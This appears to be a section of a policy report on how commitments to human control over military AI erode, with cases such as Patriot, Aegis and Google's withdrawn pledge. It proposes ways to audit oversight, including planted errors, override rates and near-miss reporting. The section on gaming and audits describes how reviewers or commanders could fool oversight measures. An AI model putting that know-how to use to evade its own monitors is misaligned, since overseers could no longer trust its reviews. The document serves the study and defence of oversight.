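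Section 1638 is weaker than its place in a statute suggests. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* confirms that Congress enacted it, but under the title "Sense of Congress", which lawmakers use to express an opinion, and it describes what AI "should not" do. The older statute on strategic missile defences has more force because it stops agencies from spending money on a system that could fire without a human decision. A Senate bill summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* would go further than section 1638 by prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI to carry out a nuclear launch.

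Some readers have already made section 1638 sound stricter than it is. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says it directs that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", but the passage it quotes contains neither "must" nor "meaningful". People misread Directive 3000.09 in much the same way in 2012.

The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept an international rule. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) called for human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. According to a United Nations summary, the vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear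 weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained.

The resolution goes further than American policy, which may explain the American vote against it. It calls for human control over the whole command and communications network, not only the decision to launch, while section 1638 leaves room for AI in that network. Washington may also have objected to any international rule. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime", though the delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general.

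After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This latest promise covers far more than nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", so an officer who approved each target in 20 seconds would meet it. Bessent also did not define a major operation, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

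There is no public sign that any government has let a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, so the core commitment appears to have held. Preparation for that decision is changing faster. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI was "integral" to the command's mission. Daryl Kimball, who runs the association, warned that the speed AI makes possible could weaken oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it.

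If software assessed an incoming attack, ranked the possible responses and wrote the summary, a President who chose one of those responses would fully satisfy the 2024 statement. But that choice could still be a poor safeguard if nobody had time to question the assessment. Something similar may have gone wrong with the target list that included the school in Minab.

### Google's pledge on weapons

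After the 2018 protests over Project Maven, Google went further than promising human control of AI. It pledged not to develop AI for weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Its published principles included a section titled "AI applications we will not pursue", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025).

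Google deleted that passage on 4 February 2025. Its new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). Google had gone from refusing to do certain work to promising to do it with suitable care. It also has the same room to interpret "appropriate" that the Pentagon has under Directive 3000.09.

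One reason the company gave was that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, which could just as easily justify more caution about weapons. Its argument that democracies should lead in AI development is stronger, because a democracy whose best engineers refuse military work may fall behind a rival whose engineers cannot refuse.

Competition and politics may have mattered too. The pledge had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes in its headline that the change came just weeks into Trump's presidency. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had attended the inauguration. The timing suggests that politics may have played a part, but it does not show why Google acted.

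Google revised its principles rather than drifting from them, because it had the authority to change them and published the new ones. But it made the removal of the old promises easy to miss. The accompanying blog post did not highlight the removal, as Bicheno notes in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* (2025). When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to that post, which did not mention the old promises, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). The Pentagon had likewise left readers to discover in 2023 that its rule on lost communications was gone.

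The 2018 protesters won a public promise but had no power to keep it in place. Anthropic's limits had a somewhat stronger basis because they were terms of a deal that the Pentagon could not change on its own. The Pentagon could still stop using the product, and it did.

### The cases side by side

| Instrument | Who could change it | Pressure it met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 guidance against Patriot's automatic mode | The Army; crews could flip the switch | Iraqi Scuds in 1991 | Crews used the mode, and by 2002 it was the default |
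| Navy preference for human decisions on Aegis ships | The Navy and each captain | Surface fighting and little time in 1988 | People kept deciding, but shot down an airliner |
| Patriot launchers on standby, 2003 | Commanders in the field | A false missile track | Failed within days |
| Weapon Safe, Patriot's consent step | The Army | Little on public record | Replaced standby; in use by 2011 |
| Air Force authority over Patriot fire | The Air Force | No further missiles to stop in 2003 | Similar limits still in place in 2017 |
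| Statute on strategic missile defences | Congress | Little until Golden Dome | In force when Hawley quoted it in 2017 |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment", 2012 | Pentagon leaders | Competition with China, demand for drones | Same words, wider exemptions |
| 2012 rule on drones that lose contact | Pentagon leaders | No reason published | Dropped in 2023 |
| British guarantee of human control, 2013 | Ministers | Fast naval defences, calls for a treaty | "Context-appropriate human involvement" by 2022 |
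| Human approval of AI-suggested targets | Commanders and senior officials | Very long target lists | Approval remains; checking reportedly fell to seconds in Gaza |
| Human decision on nuclear use | The President; Congress for section 1638 | Faster analysis, but no launch decision | Restated in 2024; a broader but looser promise followed in 2026 |
| Google's pledge, 2018 | Google | Competition and a new political climate | Withdrawn in 2025 |
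| Anthropic's limits on military use | Both parties to the contract | Demand for "any lawful use" | Ended when the Pentagon dropped the company |

### Who can set the promise aside

Commitments have been weakest where the people under pressure could drop them without asking anyone. A Patriot crew could do so by flipping a switch, and Google's managers by editing a web page. If CNN's sources are right, the officials who prepared targets in Iran could bypass the software's warnings about old intelligence.

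The Air Force's control over Patriot is the clearest contrast. A battery needs permission to fire from the Air Force, whose own pilots might die if the battery misidentifies a target. The Air Force therefore has a reason to refuse even if no one remembers the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003.

An outside body protects a commitment best when an action cannot go ahead without its consent and the body loses something if the action goes wrong. Giving authority to a separate body isn't enough by itself. The officer aboard the radar aircraft over Iraq in 1994 had the power to stop the attack on the Black Hawks but waited for the pilots to ask. NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the activities they were supposed to check.

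Moving a waiver decision away from the battlefield removes one source of pressure but may leave others. Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, so a frightened crew cannot skip it. But Deputy Secretaries also launch programmes with deadlines, as Hicks did with Replicator, and may feel pressure to grant a waiver to meet them.

### What the promise costs under pressure

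The difficulty of keeping a promise at the worst moment explains many of the same results. The 1984 guidance was easy to follow until missiles began falling on Saudi Arabia. After that, crews who followed it had to give up the setting they thought they needed to hit the missiles. Google's pledge kept the company out of work that its rivals had not ruled out.

No ballistic missile tested the Air Force restriction on Patriot in 2003, so the restriction caused no deaths that would have forced anyone to defend it. It may look like an exception because it lasted despite its risks, but its survival shows only that a risky rule can last while the harm it risks has not happened.

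An organization can make a commitment to oversight easier to keep by preparing for it. The Navy did this by putting enough trained people in the room. Assigning more officers to approve air strikes, or giving each of them fewer targets a day, would have the same effect. Without that preparation, keeping a promise of careful review means slowing down an operation that commanders want to speed up.

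### Buttons and overrides

A physical consent step is hard to reinterpret, because the missile either can launch without the operator's action or it can't. Weapon Safe has that advantage over standby, which crews and commanders could misunderstand. But a machine that requires the operator to act cannot make the operator think first.

Requiring a person to act may achieve little, as Tesla's Autopilot shows. The system steers by itself but expects the driver to stay ready, and it alerts drivers who take their hands off the wheel. Kahn and colleagues write that the driver in the first fatal American crash, in 2016, had ignored several alerts while watching a film. Regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. Tesla responded in 2023 with an update that made the alerts more prominent, but users could easily ignore the instructions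 that came with it.

An override has a similar weakness if people don't know when they will need it. Boeing's design principles make the pilot the final authority over the aircraft. When the company added software called MCAS to its 737 Max, pilots could still override it, but Boeing had not explained the change well. In two crashes that killed 346 people, and in a near-crash, the pilots did not respond as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed. Boeing had kept its principle in that the override existed, but it had not given pilots what they needed to use it.

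### Wording, publicity and law

Precise wording seems to affect how a commitment ends more than whether it ends. Google could hardly have built a weapon while claiming to keep its pledge, so it had to delete the pledge. The Pentagon has never had to delete "appropriate levels of human judgment", because almost any weapon can fit that phrase. Vague promises have lasted better, but only because they are so hard to break. Precise wording is still useful because it forces an organization to make a decision that others can see.

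Publicity works in a similar way. Journalists noticed Google's change within a day because the old text had been public, but Google did not restore the pledge. Publicity might deter an organization that expects to lose customers or face a hostile Congress if it breaks its word. Google evidently judged that it could withstand such consequences. Secret rules of engagement lack even this mild deterrent.

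Law should be the strongest protection, because the executive cannot repeal a statute by itself. However, only two of these commitments were ever law. Section 1638 states a policy without a penalty, while the statute on missile defences controls spending. Golden Dome may show whether a spending ban can hold when generals and contractors want more automation. Until then, the case for law rests more on how statutes work than on evidence that one has stopped a military from loosening human control.

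### What so few cases can show

A dozen cases are too few to tell seven explanations apart, particularly when the explanations overlap. Google's pledge took little effort to change, Google could easily drop it alone, and it was not a law, so at least three of the explanations fit what happened to it. Most of the cases also come from one country's armed forces. Many came to light through accidents and public disputes, whereas researchers may never notice a rule that crews have quietly followed for 30 years. Patriot and Aegis come closest to a controlled comparison, but even they differ in design, staffing and surroundings.

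The nuclear commitments are especially weak evidence that firm promises last. No President is known to have faced an AI system's recommendation to launch, whereas Patriot crews may have to decide about an unknown aircraft on any night of a war. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says that governments could relatively easily renounce machines that launch by themselves, but have still made no formal commitments to do so. It expects military AI to have its effects through training, doctrine and routine, which a promise about the final decision does little to constrain.

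People may also have kept control of nuclear weapons more out of fear than because of their promises. When computers falsely reported a Soviet attack in 1979, officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. They did so decades before anyone wrote a policy on AI and nuclear weapons, presumably because the consequences of a mistake were so obvious. If fear is what restrains people, a similar promise about drone strikes will be less effective when a strike seems routine.

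### Rules that cannot bend

Rigid rules can also get people killed. At Tower 22 in Jordan, a crew that refused to fire at anything uncertain would have spared the returning friendly drone but also let the attack drone through. A Patriot battery that must ask the Air Force before every shot could lose its radio link as a ballistic missile approaches.

Commanders will probably break a rule that they expect to get their soldiers killed, and they may abandon more of it than they need to. The 1984 guidance on Patriot may be an example, since a written exception for ballistic missiles alone might have kept the rest of the guidance in use.

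Such an exception would need to specify who may invoke it, which targets it covers and when it expires, or it could grow as other exceptions have. An Aegis crew can enter conditions into the system that hold an exception to its written limits. Those limits would be much harder to keep on a battery with a single switch for everything.

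## How drift can be detected before an accident

Accidents are too rare to show reliably whether people still honour a commitment to oversight. Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, and two destroyed friendly aircraft. If every engagement had the same chance of going wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance runs from roughly 2 percent to 52 percent. If the true chance was 2 in 11 and the Army had changed nothing afterwards, it would still have had an 11 percent chance of getting through its next 11 engagements without a mistake, and might have concluded that it had solved the problem. The real uncertainty is greater, because engagements in one war share the same software, training and commanders.

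An organization has to look for drift during ordinary work, when nothing seems wrong. Kahn and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing policies on autonomous systems as the technology changes, but reviewers also need something to measure.

### A procedure for one battery

The invented missile battery has the rule "An operator approves every shot." Headquarters first has to restate this rule specifically enough that someone could show it had been broken. A standard such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague for that. Headquarters might write: "No missile leaves the launcher until an operator has had the target's height, speed and identification reply on the screen for five seconds and has consented to that target alone. After a ballistic missile warning, the battery commander may use automatic mode for up to 30 minutes." A launch after two seconds, or automatic mode in the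 31st minute, would then be a breach that anyone with the logs could find.

Headquarters then chooses measures that would change if the crew stopped following the rule. Here they could be the hours spent in automatic mode, the time between display and consent, and the share of planted errors that the crew catches.

The organization records a baseline while it has good reason to think the crew is following the rule. The Department of Defense already tells regional commanders to use autonomous weapons consistently with how it tested them and trained their operators, so the conditions of the last operational test are a natural baseline. The organization should compare later readings with that baseline, because comparing each year only with the year before would hide a slow change, as it did with the shuttle's seals.

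Headquarters also has to decide, before seeing any results, what level will trigger action and what the action will be. If the battery normally spends 4 percent of its operating hours in automatic mode, the trigger might be 10 percent. Once the battery reached that level, the commander would have 30 days to return to the old practice or ask headquarters to revise the rule openly. Either response would end the drift, though the revised rule could still be a bad one.

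Someone outside the battery's chain of command has to read the results. This person needs the raw logs, a budget that the battery's superiors do not control, and the right to demand a written answer. There were many early warnings about Patriot, beginning with Hawley's in 1992, but the people who received them did not have to respond.

### What to measure

| Measure | Possible sign of drift | How it can mislead |
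|---|---|---|
| Share of time in automatic mode | Rises without a new order | Heavy missile attacks may justify the rise |
| Seconds per approval | Falls | Some targets are easy, and a slow approver may be distracted |
| Override rate | Falls towards zero | The machine may have improved |
| Exemptions and waivers | More of them | One broad exemption can matter more than ten narrow ones |
| Training hours | Fall | An hour of rote drill counts the same as an hour of hard cases |
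| Crew tenure | Falls | Long-serving operators can lose skills they never use |
| Near misses | More reports | Crews may have become more honest |
| Wording of the rule | Requirements become weaker | People can reinterpret a rule without changing a word |

Averages are especially misleading for approval times. If an officer approves 90 targets in five seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of ten others, the average is more than a minute. Headquarters would learn more from the share of approvals that took less time than a competent person needs to read the evidence.

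Exemptions need a similar correction. The useful figure is the share of shots or weapons they cover.

Training hours and tenure are easy to collect and can fall months before anyone makes a mistake. But they measure what the organization puts in, and a crew can complete all its required training without learning to question the machine.

Comparing old and new texts of a rule is enough to find changes in its wording, but to find changes in how officers interpret it, headquarters could give them a dozen short cases and ask which ones the rule allows. If half the officers think switching on automatic mode counts as approving every later shot, and the officials who wrote the rule disagree, the rule has already changed in practice. Such a survey in 2012 might have revealed how many people in the Pentagon were misreading Directive 3000.09.

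### Two overrides instead of sixteen

The override rate is the share of a machine's recommendations that people reject. It looks like a direct measure of human judgment, but it depends on the machine as well:

expected overrides = recommendations × machine's error rate × share of errors caught

Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations, 2 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. If reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, there should be 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 16 overrides. The number will vary by chance but should usually fall between about 9 and 24.

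If reviewers make only two overrides, something has almost certainly changed. The machine's error rate may have fallen to 0.25 percent while reviewers still catch 80 percent of its errors, which would leave less than one error uncaught. Or its error rate may be unchanged while reviewers catch only 10 percent of its errors, which would leave 18 uncaught.

Headquarters can tell good reviewers from poor ones by planting wrong recommendations in the queue. If it plants 20, good reviewers should catch about 16 and poor ones about two.

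Auditors could instead recheck a random sample of the targets that people approved, but this is much less efficient when errors are rare. In the original example, reviewers approve 984 targets, four of them wrongly. An auditor who rechecked 100 would have about a 65 percent chance of missing all four.

More overrides are not always better, either, because reviewers may be rejecting correct recommendations. If they also rejected 1 percent of the 980 correct recommendations, the total would rise from 16 to about 26 with no more errors caught. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports such mistakes in a study where an AI system read scans first and a radiologist read them second. The radiologists missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings, and in 13 of those they dismissed a correct AI flag. A fair test therefore has to include correct recommendations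 too.

### How many planted errors are enough

Catching five out of five planted errors proves little. A crew that catches 90 percent of errors in the long run would catch all five 59 percent of the time, and a crew that catches only half would do so 3 percent of the time.

A test supports the claim that a crew catches at least 90 percent of errors only if a crew at or below that level would probably fail it. The chance that a 90 percent crew catches all of *n* independent planted errors is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 5.2 percent for 28 errors and 4.7 percent for 29. Supporting the claim at 95 percent confidence therefore takes at least 29 errors if the crew misses none, or 46 if it misses one. Supporting a 99 percent catch rate would take 299 without a miss.

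These numbers describe everyone the test covers as a group, so if ten operators share the 29 errors, one careless operator could go unnoticed.

Planting too many errors also spoils the test, because people may become more alert when errors are common. Adding 29 errors to the 1,000 recommendations in the example would raise the share of wrong ones from 2 percent to almost 5 percent. Spreading the 29 over 10,000 recommendations would raise it only to about 2.3 percent. But at the average pace of the American strikes on Iran, 10,000 targets would take about a month, which is far too long to warn anyone about the first day, so the measurement has to start in peacetime.

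### Why people miss rare errors

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for weapons in simulated X-rays of baggage. When the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of weapons people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Wolfe's team later tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of bags, with weapons rare in all but the fourth. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners found more of the weapons in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

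People are even more likely to miss extremely rare targets. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied players of a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

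The effect also appears in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's breast screening over nine months. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted scan. They missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed only 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

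The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists did worse when they thought real patients depended on them, so lack of motivation is unlikely to explain it.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could distinguish targets from other objects about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they wanted different amounts of evidence before reporting one. This difference was large, though smaller studies tended to find bigger effects, so the average may be too high. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ.

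If operators react in the same way to a machine's errors, they will catch a smaller share of them as the machine improves. The total number of uncaught errors can still fall. If the machine's error rate fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent and the operators' catch rate from 80 percent to 50 percent, uncaught errors would fall from four per 1,000 recommendations to one. But the organization would be relying more on the machine and less on its operators, and should not describe the operators' role as unchanged. None of these experiments used air defence crews, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

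### Planted errors as a remedy

Airports in many countries already routinely test their baggage screeners with fake threats. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real traveller's bag. If the screener spots it, the system reveals that the threat was not real. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

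Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for the letter T among Ls. Only 10 percent of the ordinary screens contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained one and showed students the answer afterwards. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Those who saw only one of the letters in the extra screens got no better at finding the other.

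This suggests that planting only misidentified aircraft would do little to help an air defence crew notice a false missile track. The planted errors need to cover the ways the system is known to fail, and crews will still be weakest on failures nobody has thought of.

Other studies also give reason to keep expectations modest. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for missed targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that these also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

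Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every decision whether they were right made the effect of rarity worse, probably because it kept reminding them that there was usually nothing to find. An organization could therefore explain to a crew the planted errors it missed, without confirming every routine approval.

### Testing a crew that has live missiles

Headquarters should not plant false tracks in a missile battery while its launchers are ready to fire, because a false track led to the loss of an American F/A-18 in 2003. It can test crews on a simulator or with the launchers disconnected, but the crews will then know it is a test. The radiologists' results suggest that crews will probably do better on such a test than on an ordinary night.

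Targeting software is easier to test because there is a delay between approval and attack. Evans and colleagues kept their inserted scans out of official patient records, and told radiologists that a scan had been inserted only if they tried to file a final report of an abnormality. A military could likewise insert an invented target and block it before it reached anyone who could order a strike. The block would need its own tests, and should not depend on the officer noticing that the target is false.

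Planted errors also test only part of a system. Threat Image Projection tests the person reading the X-ray, while an undercover tester with a real bag tests the whole checkpoint. In a 2015 internal test by Homeland Security, American airport screeners failed to stop 95 percent of dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. For a missile battery, the equivalent of an undercover test is an exercise that also covers its radio links, headquarters and identification codes.

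### Near misses in aviation

Near misses are much more common than accidents, but people have to be willing to report them. American aviation has collected such reports since 1976, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA agreed to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to the FAA's *ASRS*. *NASA ASRS reports*, from the pilots' association AOPA, says the investigation of a 1974 airline crash had shown that people were not sharing information.

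Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which does not employ, license or regulate them. NASA (2021) calls itself an "honest broker" and notes that the rules restrict how reports can be used for discipline. A pilot who files within ten days of breaking a rule can also qualify to have the penalty waived.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts the number of reports at about 400 a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. More people came to know about the system, and the waiver gives pilots a reason to report even minor mistakes, so the 22-fold increase doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. The annual total fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, which NASA attributes to the drop in flights during the pandemic.

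A raw count of near misses is a poor measure of drift because it also depends on the level of activity and on people's willingness to report. Dividing the count by operating hours or by the number of aircraft tracked corrects only for activity. To avoid relying on people to report, an air defence force could have its systems automatically log each time they label as hostile an aircraft that later turns out to be friendly. Reports would still be essential for explaining what the crew saw and why it held fire.

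The system also shows how to make reporting safe. The reported Patriot near misses of 1991 remained anecdotes. Crews are more likely to leave a record for others to study if they can report such events to an outside body without risking punishment. The Senate committee's proposed incident repository would need similar protections, or it may mostly contain failures too obvious to hide.

### Recent proposals for auditing oversight

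The human oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, have prompted useful work on how to test oversight. Article 14 requires that people overseeing high-risk AI can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained, or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they catch errors. Checklists cost little but may certify oversight that does not work. Experiments with overseers require expertise and money, and their results may not apply elsewhere.

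Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with an experiment, which would be used where the checklist gives no clear answer. This is probably too lenient for weapons, since Patriot crews could have passed a checklist in 2003. They had an operator at the console, a way to stop the missile and a training certificate. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that an operator can take control at any time. This is useful, but it does not show that the operator will know when to take control.

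*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes more demanding indicators for AI that writes and tests software. These include how many planted faults reviewers catch without help, how their override rate compares with the machine's measured error rate, and how long they take to halt the system in a drill. Ghanem also wants reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. An auditor could then count how often reviewers change their judgment to match the machine's, which is a nearly direct measure of automation bias.

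Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing", but this holds only over enough decisions. If a machine is wrong on average once in 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors still has about a 45 percent chance of making no overrides in 1,000 recommendations.

Another of Ghanem's measures addresses a weakness in planted tests, which is that the planted errors may be easier to catch than the machine's own:

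shared-failure ratio = share of the machine's own errors missed ÷ share of planted errors missed

If reviewers miss 10 percent of planted errors but later checks show that they missed 40 percent of the machine's own, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 4. A high ratio suggests that the reviewers and the machine share a blind spot, such as not knowing that the database entry for the school in Minab was outdated. An officer who caught every invented target might still have approved the school as a target. Ghanem's article proposes these measures but reports no new experiment.

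*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work and whether any defect was found during review, afterwards, or once the work was in use. A targeting staff could keep the same record for mistaken targets. If a growing share were found only after the strike, review would be getting worse even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same.

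*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as checking rejection rates, review times and training, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. Reading cases is slow, but it may be the only way to find out whether an officer who spent ten minutes on a case was studying the evidence.

### Gaming, secrecy and false alarms

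People will adapt to any measure that affects their careers. Operators who must spend five seconds on each target can leave the screen open and look away. Officers whose superiors want more overrides can reject a few targets at random. Pairing measures makes this harder, because random rejections would count as mistakes when a planted test includes correct recommendations. Headquarters should also vary the planted cases. It should use poor results mainly to decide who needs more training or time, because crews will warn one another about upcoming tests if a missed case can end a career.

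Commanders can also cheat by moving the trigger after a bad month or leaving out data from a difficult week. The outside reader should therefore keep a copy of the original baseline and receive logs directly from the system.

Secrecy is a more legitimate obstacle, because an enemy would like to know which batteries have inexperienced crews or how quickly operators approve a shot. But the reader can be someone with a security clearance, and a yearly public report could state how many triggers units crossed and how many cases led to a revised rule, without naming a unit or a weapon. The Pentagon's testing office could do this work if it keeps enough staff after the proposed budget cut.

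A system with many triggers will also raise false alarms. If a battery uses eight independent measures, and each has a 5 percent chance of crossing its trigger in a normal month, at least one will do so in about a third of normal months. Commanders will soon ignore the alarms if each one takes a battery out of service. When a single measure crosses its trigger, the response should be a check that takes little effort, such as inspecting the logs or running a planted test. Restrictions on the weapon can wait until that check finds a problem, unless the first sign is already serious.

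Greater vigilance can also lead reviewers to reject correct recommendations. In the earlier example, reviewers missed four errors in 1,000 recommendations. If a campaign to make them more suspicious led them to catch all four but also to reject 3 percent of the correct recommendations, they would turn down about 29 valid targets. That may be acceptable for an air strike that can wait a day, but for a battery under missile attack, each wrong rejection could let a missile through.
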